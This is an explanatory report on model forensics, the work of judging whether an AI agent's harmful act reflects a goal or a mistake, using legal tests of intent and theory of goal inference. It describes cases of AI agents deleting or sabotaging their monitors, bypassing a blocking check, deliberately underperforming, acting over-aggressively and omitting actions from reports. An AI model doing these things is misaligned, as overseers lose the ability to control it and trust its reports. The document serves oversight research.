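# Inferring whether a model's harmful output reflects a goal or a mistake

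## Goals, mistakes and what lies between them

AI companies run language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by editing files, running commands and sending messages, often with nobody watching each step. Sometimes an agent does something harmful, and somebody has to work out why. Researchers call this investigation model forensics. The same act can come from a goal the model was pursuing, carelessness, a misread instruction or a lack of ability.

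*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by model forensics researchers, opens with a coding agent that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. The deletion looks the same whether the agent was trying to avoid the delay that monitoring adds or trying to escape oversight, but the required response differs. If the agent was trying to avoid the delay, a simple pattern-matching filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive defences. Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, start from a similar case, in which a coding agent has put a bug in the code that monitors it. They add that a confused model also needs a response, but a different one. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment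 in Summer 2026*, ask whether the models whose failures they provoked in simulated workplaces missed the harm or recognised it and proceeded.

### What the system knew

The usual vocabulary comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper. In a *mistake*, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out, not knowing that the line needs maintenance. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by confidently giving answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checks. The forensics researchers use both terms and consider the user's intent as well as the developer's.

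The distinction depends on what "know" means, and Shah and colleagues define it very broadly. A system knows about a harm whenever the harm has an *intrinsic reason*, meaning a factor that the system could in principle predict and that must therefore lie in the model or its training. The model need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect it. An *extrinsic reason* lies in the model's surroundings, as when a model jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral. By this definition, a loan-scoring system that marks applicants down for belonging to a protected group is misaligned, even if nothing in it resembles a thought about the group. A trading system is also misaligned if training rewarded insider trades that nobody caught and so led it to "honestly believe"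 that its insider trading is legitimate.

That broad sense suits a paper about what oversight has to cover, but it is less useful to an investigator, because finding that the cause lay somewhere inside the model does not settle whether the deletion was subversion. From here on, this report uses "misalignment" in the narrower sense, meaning that the system caused harm while knowing that it went against what the user or developer wanted. The forensics researchers define misalignment by what the model knew, but elsewhere in the same essay they describe it as causing harm intentionally. Knowledge and intent are different tests, and a well-known case in American constitutional law deals with the difference.

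### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Helen Feeney worked for the state of Massachusetts for twelve years. In 1971 she had the second-highest score on the civil service examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The state ranked her sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score got the job. State law ranked every veteran who passed the examination above every non-veteran, and over 98% of the veterans in Massachusetts were men. Feeney sued under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. In *Discriminatory Impact and Intent Under the Equal Protection Clause*, Weinzweig (1983) calls hers the first sex discrimination case under that clause to depend directly on the impact of a law whose wording was neutral.

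Feeney's best argument was that people intend the foreseeable consequences of what they do, and that the harm to women was inevitable. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the premise. The majority wrote that nobody could seriously argue that the legislature was unaware that most veterans are men. But the Court ruled against Feeney, seven to two, because discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of consequences. The legislature must have chosen its course at least in part "because of", and not merely "in spite of", the harm to women.

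The Court's test of purpose and Shah and colleagues' test of knowledge give opposite answers on the same facts. The legislature knew how the law would affect women, so it meets the test of knowledge, but it did not act in order to produce that effect, so it does not meet the test of purpose. Similarly, suppose the coding agent deleted the monitor to save time, knowing that its developer wanted the monitor kept. That is misalignment by the knowledge test, even though the agent was not trying to escape oversight. A developer would want to know both what the agent knew and what it was trying to do. Its knowledge shows that it will override wishes it understands. Its purpose helps predict what it will do next. An agent that only wants speed will probably leave a monitor alone once the monitor no longer slows it down, but an agent that wants to go unwatched will not.

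Criminal law has names for these steps, which Ashton (2021) ranks in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*. The highest is direct intent, where the actor aims at the result. Below it is oblique intent, which covers side effects that the actor knows are virtually certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if it explodes, and English courts can treat that as enough for murder. The law therefore does not always require purpose; whether it does depends on what is at stake in the finding. Ashton expects algorithms to do harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, which would make oblique intent the important category for AI.

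### The cases in between

*Recklessness* is the next level down. It means going ahead despite signs of serious harm, without aiming at the harm. English law now requires that the person was aware of the risk, so someone who creates a danger without noticing it is not reckless. Anthropic found something close to this in its model Claude Mythos Preview, which took overly aggressive actions to finish tasks, using methods its users would not have endorsed. Anthropic's investigation pointed to an overzealous drive to complete the user's goals, strong enough to outweigh the riskiness of the actions. A simple split between knowing and not knowing handles such a case badly, because the model knows only that harm is possible.

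Self-serving reasoning makes it even harder to tell a goal from a mistake. *Model Incrimination*, which covers six test environments, describes one in which Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a small coding job that ended in saving its changes to a library. A check blocked the save because the library was already full of errors. The model could fix them all, or bypass the check and break its instructions, and it bypassed the check in 13% of runs. Its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts, contained complaints that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, along with assurances that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The paper concludes that the model has a real disposition towards less effort. The researchers could not show that it believed it was going against the user's wishes, and they say that confounds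 in their tests limit how much its apparent innocence shows. If a model has convinced itself that its approach serves the user better, there may be no clear answer to whether it knew it was acting against the user's wishes. Self-serving reasoning may also matter outside the laboratory, since Anthropic found "biased reasoning" by Claude Mythos 5 in one of the 2026 cybersecurity incidents.

A model that misreads an instruction acts deliberately but believes it is obeying. DeepSeek R1 took a mathematics test whose documentation described what would happen to its deployment if it scored too well. It often read that passage as an instruction to underperform and followed it. An observer who saw only the scores could easily have called this sabotage.

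A system can also competently pursue a goal nobody meant to give it. This is called *goal misgeneralization*, a term that dates from work on much simpler agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts how Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2022 with an agent that kept its abilities in unfamiliar surroundings but pursued the wrong goal. In the standard example, which also appears in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin. Nothing was wrong with the reward, but getting the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always went together in training, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level.

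Also in 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, ran an experiment that separates this failure from lack of ability. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start. It trained beside an expert bot that visited them correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- They flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, which is a failure of ability.
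- They swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered skilfully round the obstacles and followed its new partner, piling up penalties that it could observe.

Their definition has three conditions. The model must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they judge by whether a little tuning would get it to do the task. Its behaviour must not fit the intended goal. And its behaviour must fit some other goal. The model does not need to have an inner "desire" or even represent a goal internally.

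The right remedy depends on whether a harmful output reflects a goal or a mistake. Shah and colleagues (2025) attribute mistakes to missing ability or information and recommend more capable systems as a large part of the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why greater capability can make things worse when the problem is the goal. Suppose an agent plans using one model of how the world works and another of which outcomes are valuable. Improving the first model reduces the agent's mistakes, but if the second is biased, the agent also gets better at pursuing the wrong outcomes.

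Whether a misgeneralized goal counts as misalignment depends on the definition. The 2025 paper lists it as one of two sources of misalignment, along with flawed rewards, because the fault lies in the system. Under the narrower definition, the answer depends on what the system knows. Nothing in the sphere experiment shows that the agent had any notion of its designers' wishes. A current language model can usually state what its user wants, so a model with the same flaw is more likely to know what was wanted, though this has to be shown in each case.

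### Why discrimination law is a useful comparison

American discrimination law distinguishes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on job discrimination, forbids adverse decisions "because of" such a trait. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, the Supreme Court read those words as requiring courts to consider all the reasons behind a decision, legitimate and illegitimate. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another. Some statutes make this unlawful without proof of intent, but the Constitution does not. In *Washington v. Davis*, three years before *Feeney*, the Court upheld a job-related test that white candidates passed at a higher rate, because nobody had shown that racial discrimination played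 a part in creating it. Feeney could easily prove disparate impact, but Title VII contains an exception for veterans' preferences, and both sides assumed that it ruled out a claim under the statute. She therefore had to rely on the Constitution, which required her to prove intent.

AI evaluation has a rough counterpart to each. A count of how often a model's actions do damage resembles evidence of impact, and a developer can withdraw a model based on that count alone. To choose between the cheap filter and the expensive defences, the developer has to judge why the model does damage.

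Courts have had to form such views with poor evidence, because decision-makers seldom admit a forbidden motive. Justice Marshall, dissenting in *Feeney*, wrote that reliable evidence of subjective intentions is seldom obtainable, and the majority agreed that proof must usually rest on objective factors. Innocent explanations are also common, and in AI they have been very common so far. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten alarming behaviours that turned out to have innocent explanations. For example, when testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's search results, the model made up different results, which looked like deceit in its maker's favour. Anthropic found that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, text planted to hijack it, and had learned in training to ignore such text. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026)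 criticise what they call anthropomorphic misalignment research and argue that many studies in the area need stronger evidence before anyone bases critical safety decisions on them.

The law is most useful, however, because judges have to write down their rules of inference, where others can challenge them. In a footnote, the *Feeney* majority granted that an inevitable harm supports a strong inference that somebody wanted it. But it called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and found that this one failed because the policy was legitimate and its history indicated that the harm was not the aim. Marshall would have reversed the burden of proof and required the state to show that sex played no part, because the impact was so lopsided. An evaluator faced with a deleted monitor must also decide where to place the burden of proof. For employment cases, the courts have gone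 further and built a three-step test for distinguishing real reasons from false ones.

One objection is that a model has no single mind in which to look for a motive. Jack Lindsey, whose views the forensics researchers report, suggests that one circuit in a model may drive a behaviour while another represents disapproval of it. The objection is fair, but the legislature in *Feeney* also had many members with many reasons, and the justices still asked what it was "up to". A bigger problem for the comparison is that judges have some sense of which motives are likely because they have spent their lives among people, and that sense may not carry over to models.

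Investigators of a model can get evidence that courts cannot. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look at his intent, and replies that algorithms can be opened. With language models, the first place to look is the chain of thought, although it may not reflect what drives the behaviour. Aditya and Gerson found a case in which the motive with the largest measured effect was not the one the model cited most. Investigators can also use resampling, which is impossible with a person. They rerun the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after an edit, and count how often it acts the same way.

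A model may recognise that it could be in a test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change the behaviour under study. Aditya and Gerson distinguish it from a weaker state in which the model finds the setting artificial but has not worked out what the test measures, and so has no clear way to game it. Lynch and colleagues drew their main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being evaluated, but they note that this is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

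## Theory: why behaviour alone does not identify a goal

An evaluator who has only a record of a system's actions must infer its goal from them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a formal version of this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an agent and tries to infer its reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and so encodes the agent's goal.

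Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves the best action the same, so the observer never learns the scale and does not need it. A worse problem is that a reward equal for all actions fits anything the agent does, because it makes every behaviour optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the observer narrow down the possible rewards by choosing the environments in which to watch the agent. But it assumes that the agent always acts optimally. Someone investigating a harmful act cannot assume that, because a mistake is one of the possible explanations.

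### One behaviour, two opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent is rational. They split an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the agent's *policy*, π = p(R), which specifies what the agent does in every situation. They also assume the observer knows the whole policy, which is far more than any real evaluator knows, so gaps in the observed behaviour cannot explain their result.

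Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it is given. An observer who knows nothing about the planner therefore cannot rule out any goal.

The same problem arises with planners that respond to their reward, which seem less contrived than a planner that ignores it. In an example with invented numbers, the coding agent that deletes its monitor has a reward R of +1 for deleting it and −1 for keeping it. A perfect planner picks the action with the highest reward, so it deletes the monitor. A planner that always picks the action with the lowest reward would also delete the monitor if its reward were −R.

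| Agent | Reward for keeping | Reward for deleting | Picks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner, reward R | −1 | +1 | the highest | deletes |
| Perfectly wrong planner, reward −R | +1 | −1 | the lowest | deletes |

A skilled saboteur and a loyal agent that gets everything exactly wrong can behave the same way in every situation. If the saboteur uses planner p to pursue reward R, the matching loyal agent has reward −R and planner −p, which treats each reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, so both agents follow the same policy, and further observations of their behaviour would not separate them.

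### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Adding a couple of symbols to a program that describes p and R turns it into one that describes −p and −R. The two explanations are about equally simple, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between a goal and its opposite.

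They add that some very simple explanations are useless, such as that the agent wants nothing and just follows its policy, or that its only desire is to do exactly what it does. Both explanations are barely longer than a program for the policy itself. They argue that a realistic account of a person is much longer because it must cover details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

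This part of the argument is weaker, and they label it a conjecture. A realistic account could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The useless explanations would then be slightly longer than the realistic account, because they have to contain the behaviour. This objection does not apply to the reversed pair, because that pair is always about as long as the realistic account.

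### What people add

The observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward that the behaviour does not show. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. The strongest is full rationality. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that an observer who can assume full rationality and design the agent's tasks can identify the reward. A common weaker assumption is that the agent makes random mistakes but picks better actions more often than worse ones. This rules out the perfectly wrong planner, but it misleads the observer when errors are systematic, because a repeated mistake looks like a preference.

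Another approach is to observe less skilled agents alongside an expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) proves that this can greatly reduce the ambiguity. An evaluator might try this with weaker and stronger models from one family, but would have to assume that they share a goal. All such methods need a model of how goals lead to behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture this relationship in humans.

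Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people tell incompetence from ill will every day, and point out that people's judgements of one another often match. They conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation, since the theorem applies to human observers too. The everyday practice is therefore consistent with the theorem, and shows that the right background knowledge can make the inference work.

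Much of that knowledge concerns what mistakes look like. A careless agent should delete some harmless files as well as the monitor, and should sometimes damage its own work. If an agent handles files flawlessly except where an error would free it from oversight, explaining the deletion as a mistake requires a planner that fails only in those cases. The theorem does not rule out such a planner, but few observers would consider it likely.

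People can also run tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one in which researchers moved the coin in the coin-collecting game, and the agent ignored it and went to where it used to be. The goals "get the coin" and "go to that spot" predicted the same behaviour until the coin moved. Concluding that the agent was pursuing the spot still requires an assumption about its planner, namely that the agent was able to reach the coin in its new place.

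Looking inside the agent may also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a very strong poker hand, Bob bets as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want to win his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. These opposite goals produce the same call, but the programs behind them differ, because one estimates Bob's hand from the cards and the other from his manner. Reading the program would reveal Alice's goal, provided that a variable called "card estimate" really holds an estimate based on the cards. The variables inside a neural network have no such labels, so researchers must first work out what they represent.

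Real evaluators can also run only a finite number of tests, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that under these conditions, two models with different aims can behave the same way on every test but differently elsewhere. The result assumes that the set of possible explanations includes such pairs, which is plausible for large language models.

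### Measuring goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* lets an observer treat a system as having beliefs and goals whenever that helps predict its behaviour, without first finding them inside the system. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use this idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. They model cheese-seeking mice at every rate of success, each otherwise as random as possible. They then choose the model that best predicts the real mouse's behaviour and measure how much better its predictions are than a coin toss.

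For a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model's average log-probability is −0.50, against −0.69 for the coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it. This is the same ambiguity as in the reversed pair, because the score shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese but not whether the mouse wants it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance. But an observer who reads that score as dislike of cheese must assume that the mouse is not just very bad at getting what it wants.

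The comparison with chance matters more for an investigator, because mistakes are seldom random. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. A model that misreads its documentation as an order to fail a test will fail it skilfully, and could score as highly as a saboteur. MacDermott and colleagues also warn against scoring a language model on the text it outputs, because any system that always responds the same way looks perfectly directed at producing its own output.

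Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address lack of ability. They ask how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that random choice gives a tower 14 cm high, a model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and the model builds one of 16 cm. Its score is 0.5. To estimate what each model's skill would allow, the researchers tested each skill separately. Then they gave the same models, all available by April 2025, larger tasks, such as building the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements of the blocks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should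 probably measure again, and continued without doing so.

Such a result is evidence against a lack of ability, but it does not establish carelessness. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, and they note that developers may also have trained the models to keep their outputs short or finish promptly. A low score could reflect carelessness or the pursuit of one of those other aims.

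A model may also fail because it is missing information. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, had to cross a grid with walls to reach a goal square. The researchers trained probes to decode the model's internal map of the grid from its activations, and checked its bad moves against that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88% in fairly open grids and 37% in the densest mazes. Many apparent failures may therefore have been sensible moves based on a bad map. However, the probes identified only about 70% of squares correctly, and the evidence is correlational so far, since editing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves.

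The same experiments also produced behaviour that fits neither explanation well. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the model's non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that training had taught the model to associate keys with progress in games.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a mouse in a grid. If the grid has no cheese, every route is equally good, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. If it has cheese, the mouse may want cheese in general, that particular piece or an end to its hunger. Under the intentional stance, several of these answers can be right at once, as long as each predicts well in its own context. A goal-directedness score then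 describes how well the system fits the observer's chosen model, not a property of the system alone. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. This is a reason not to expect goals to sit in a fixed place, though reading raw weights is a much cruder method than the activation probes that Arghal and colleagues used.

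Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may still be useful heuristics, and much of the ambiguity they describe would not matter to an evaluator. An evaluator does not need to know whether the coding agent dislikes delay in general or only today's delay, but does need to know whether it wanted to avoid delay or oversight. An evaluator who compares "it wanted to escape oversight" only with random behaviour may find strong support for it, even when "it wanted to save time" predicts the agent's behaviour just as well.

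Good prediction may not be enough. The essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes Dennett's aim of predicting an agent from the aim of finding out what the agent wants in order to satisfy it. Treating the agent as a saboteur or as a perfectly wrong loyalist gives equally good predictions, but a developer who wants to repair the agent has to know whether to change its goal or its planning.

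### Whether there is a single motive

Models may also fail by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal, a possibility that Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) consider in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They run a model repeatedly on the same task and split its error into bias, which is consistent across runs, and variance, which differs between runs. They treat a failure as less coherent when variance makes up a larger share of the error. They expect that future systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a bad goal. However, the relationship between model size and incoherence varied across their experiments.

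*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models fine-tuned (trained further) to take on a particular character. Their behaviour changed in a coherent and lasting way across many contexts, while their general abilities stayed intact. The two papers cover different kinds of failure, so they do not contradict each other. Researchers need to find out whether a model has a stable motive separately for each model and each behaviour.

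Repeated runs help with that but do not settle it. A model that misreads an instruction the same way every time shows high bias but has no harmful goal. Conversely, Kimi K2 Thinking's disposition towards less effort led it to bypass the error check in only a minority of runs. A motive can be one of several influences and decide the outcome only sometimes. It is then useful to ask how much the motive raises the chance of the harmful act, which can be answered without assuming the model has a single coherent aim.

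### How much one act should change the estimate

Bayes' rule shows how to combine an observation with prior knowledge. In an invented example, an evaluator thinks, before looking at an incident, that there is a 5% chance that the agent has a harmful goal and a 95% chance that any harm it does is a mistake. The harmful act in the incident would occur with probability 0.9 if the agent had the goal and 0.3 if it were making a mistake.

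- Harmful goal and the act: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- Mistake and the act: 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285
- Probability of a harmful goal, given the act: 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.285) ≈ 14%

The act has nearly tripled the probability of a harmful goal, to 14%, but a mistake is still about six times as likely. Whether 14% is enough to justify restricting the agent depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If the prior were 20%, the same act would raise the probability to 43%.

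The update depends on the *likelihood ratio*, here 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3, and not just on the 0.9 probability that a saboteur would act this way. If a confused agent would also have done so with probability 0.9, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate would stay at 5%. An observation changes the estimate only when the two explanations give it different probabilities. For the reversed pair, the ratio is 1 for every possible observation. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* states that the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions "will never change".

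A good test is therefore one for which the explanations predict different results. Suppose the evaluator adds a note to the monitoring file explaining what it does and that the developer wants it kept, then runs the agent again. The agent might delete the file with probability 0.8 if it had the harmful goal, but only 0.1 if the first deletion was a mistake. A second deletion would then be 8 times as likely under the harmful goal, and would raise the estimated probability of that goal from 14% to about 56%. If the agent left the file alone, the estimate would fall to about 3%.

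We would learn much less from repeating the original situation ten times. If the agent misreads the file's name once, it will probably misread it every time, so after the first run each further deletion is about as likely under a mistake as under the goal. Multiplying ten ratios of 3 would wrongly make a harmful goal look almost certain, because multiplying them is valid only if each run is independent evidence.

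The 0.3 probability that a mistaken agent would do this is the hardest number to justify. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the probability of a behaviour given a goal is undefined until the observer assigns probabilities to the possible planners, so using Bayes' rule does not remove the problem they raise. An evaluator can estimate the number from how often similar models make similar errors in harmless settings, but this assumes that the errors carry over to harmful ones. American courts have no such error rates for employers, and rely in part on a presumption about acts that an employer leaves unexplained.

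## Case law: how American courts infer intent

That presumption is part of the three-step test for employment cases that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), which involved a mechanic who wanted his job back.

Green, who was Black, worked for the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general workforce reduction. A long-time civil rights activist, he protested that his layoff and the company's hiring were racially motivated. In one protest, he and other activists stopped their cars on the roads to the plant as the morning shift began, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. In another, somebody chained and padlocked the front door of an office building with company employees inside. Judges disagreed about the extent of Green's involvement in the second protest, and the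 Supreme Court did not settle the question. About three weeks after that protest, the company advertised for mechanics. Green applied, but the company rejected him, citing the two protests.

Green sued under Title VII, saying that the company had rejected him because of his race. The company denied it. The Court, which was unanimous, set out the order in which the two sides should present their evidence:

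1. Prima facie case: the applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, that the employer rejected him, and that it then went on looking for people with his qualifications.
2. Stated reason: the employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection.
3. Pretext: the applicant gets a fair opportunity to show that the stated reason was a cover for discrimination.

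Green had a prima facie case, since the company wanted mechanics and accepted that his past work was satisfactory. The company gave the blockade as its reason for rejecting him. The Court sent the case back so that Green could try to prove that this reason was a pretext, and suggested that he look for comparators, here white employees whom the company had kept or rehired after comparably serious acts against it. The trial judge had already found, on a separate claim, that the protests were the company's only reason. The justices did not say that this finding was wrong, but they insisted that Green have the chance to test the company's explanation.

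### What shifts and what does not

Lawyers call this procedure burden-shifting, which is a little misleading because only the plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove anything. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) restates the rules from *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). The plaintiff must first prove the prima facie case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. *Burdine* calls this burden "not onerous". The employer must then state a legitimate reason for its decision. If it does, the plaintiff must prove, by the same standard, that this was not the true reason.

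The burden of persuading the court that the employer discriminated on purpose "remains at all times with the plaintiff". Only the duty to give a reason shifts to the employer. The U.S. Supreme Court had been less clear about this in *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), where the majority described the employer's task as "proving" that it acted on a legitimate consideration, and shortly afterwards wrote that it need only "articulate" one.

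*Burdine* gives the plaintiff two ways to win. One is to convince the court that discrimination is the likelier motive, and the other is to discredit the reason the employer gave, by proving it "unworthy of credence". A court can therefore treat a false explanation as evidence about the employer's real motive.

### Why an unexplained rejection counts as evidence

The prima facie case contains no direct evidence of what the employer was thinking, but the Court explained in *Furnco* why it still supports an inference about intent. Furnco relined blast furnaces and hired a new crew of bricklayers for each job. Its superintendent took no applications at the site and hired only people he knew to be good or others had recommended. Three qualified Black bricklayers applied at the gate. Two never got an offer, and the third got one only much later.

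The justices agreed that the bricklayers had a prima facie case. They argued that people seldom act without any reason, "especially in a business setting", so if the plaintiff eliminates the legitimate reasons for a rejection, the employer more likely than not acted on an illegitimate one, such as race.

This argument starts by eliminating innocent explanations. Showing that the applicant was qualified rules out the most obvious innocent reason for rejecting him, and showing that the employer kept looking rules out another, that there was no job to fill. The Court then made an assumption about the explanations that remain, based on experience of how employers behave.

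The presumption of discrimination is sound only if employers rarely reject applicants for legitimate reasons other than a lack of qualifications or a lack of vacancies. Suppose that out of 100 rejections, 60 happen because the applicant is unqualified, 25 because there is no vacancy, 5 for some other legitimate reason and 10 because of race. Proof that the applicant was qualified and the job was open rules out 85 of the 100, so the probability that race was the reason rises from 10% to 67% (10 of the remaining 15). If 30 rejections had been for other legitimate reasons instead of 5, with fewer unqualified applicants, the same proof would have raised the probability only to 25%.

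Green was qualified and the job was open, so ruling out those two reasons for rejecting him pointed to race. But a prima facie case does not rule out every other reason, such as Green's part in a blockade of the plant, which the company had to raise itself. For this reason the U.S. Supreme Court said in *Furnco* that a prima facie case is not a finding of discrimination, and faulted the appeals court for treating the two as nearly the same. Furnco could offer evidence about its motive, including the fact that Black bricklayers had worked 13.3% of the days on the job, when 5.7% of bricklayers in the relevant labour force belonged to minority groups. Such figures were relevant but not conclusive, because an employer with a balanced workforce can still discriminate against a particular applicant.

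The appeals court had also faulted Furnco for not using a hiring method that would let it consider more minority applicants. The Supreme Court replied that an employer needs a legitimate reason for its decision but does not have to show that it chose the best procedure. An evaluator could make a similar mistake with a model. An agent that passes up a safer way to do its task may be showing poor judgement, but this is weak evidence of a harmful goal.

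### More than one motive

Elimination works best when a decision has a single cause. Many decisions have several, so an employer can give a true reason and still have discriminated. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), a plurality of the justices concluded that the three-step procedure does not fit such cases. Under Title VII, a plaintiff now wins by showing that a protected trait was "a motivating factor", even if other factors played a part. A plaintiff can prove this with circumstantial evidence, from which the court has to infer the motive. In *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003), the Court repeated an old rule that such evidence may be "more certain, satisfying and persuasive than direct evidence".

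A model's harmful action may also have mixed motives. Suppose the coding agent's instructions were ambiguous, and one reading allowed it to delete the monitor. The ambiguity is an innocent explanation, but the agent may also have preferred that reading because it had a goal of getting rid of the monitor. An evaluator who stops at the ambiguity will miss this possibility. To test for it, the evaluator could clarify the instruction and run the agent again. If, hypothetically, deletions fell from 40% of runs to 10%, ambiguity would explain most of them, but the remaining deletions would still need an explanation.

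As with Kimi K2 Thinking's disposition towards less effort, the useful question is how much a motive contributed, not whether it was the only one. An evaluator can estimate this from repeated runs, but a court has to infer it from a single past decision.

### Weighing all the evidence together

Some plaintiffs have evidence that does not fit neatly into any of the three steps, such as a manager's hostile remarks, a changed explanation for a dismissal, or bad treatment of a whole group of employees. Courts can consider this evidence together and ask whether a reasonable jury could infer intent from it. Lawyers often call such a body of evidence a "convincing mosaic".

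*One Year After Ames*, a review by the law firm Woods Rogers, describes two recent appeals court decisions that show the difference this makes. In *Hollis v. Morgan State University*, a trial judge decided that some allegedly discriminatory statements were not "direct" evidence and then left them out of the analysis. The Fourth Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, reversed this in part. Remarks that do not prove intent by themselves can still count alongside the other evidence. In *Pratt v. Wisconsin Aluminum Foundry*, the Seventh Circuit considered workplace culture, how comparable employees were treated, and inconsistent explanations together, and noted that neither plaintiffs nor courts have to use the three steps.

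Leigh Anne St. Charles, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts*, welcomes the change. She argues that a narrow focus on pretext limits plaintiffs to attacking their employers' stated reasons, when other evidence might show discrimination better.

Model forensics researchers give similar advice. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that when no single piece of evidence is conclusive, investigators collect several weak pieces that do not share the same confounds. If the pieces share a confound, one explanation can account for all of them, which is also why repeating an unchanged test adds little. For example, if an agent deletes the monitor, omits this from its report, and does the same in a second test built from the same template, it may have taken the setting for a game both times.

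When all the evidence is weighed together, someone who already suspects the model can collect incriminating details without ever looking for an innocent explanation. Elimination avoids this by starting with the innocent explanations, so an evaluator should go through those first and then weigh the remaining evidence as a whole. Evidence short of a confession, such as a chain-of-thought complaint about the monitor, should stay in the record, as the statements in *Hollis* did.

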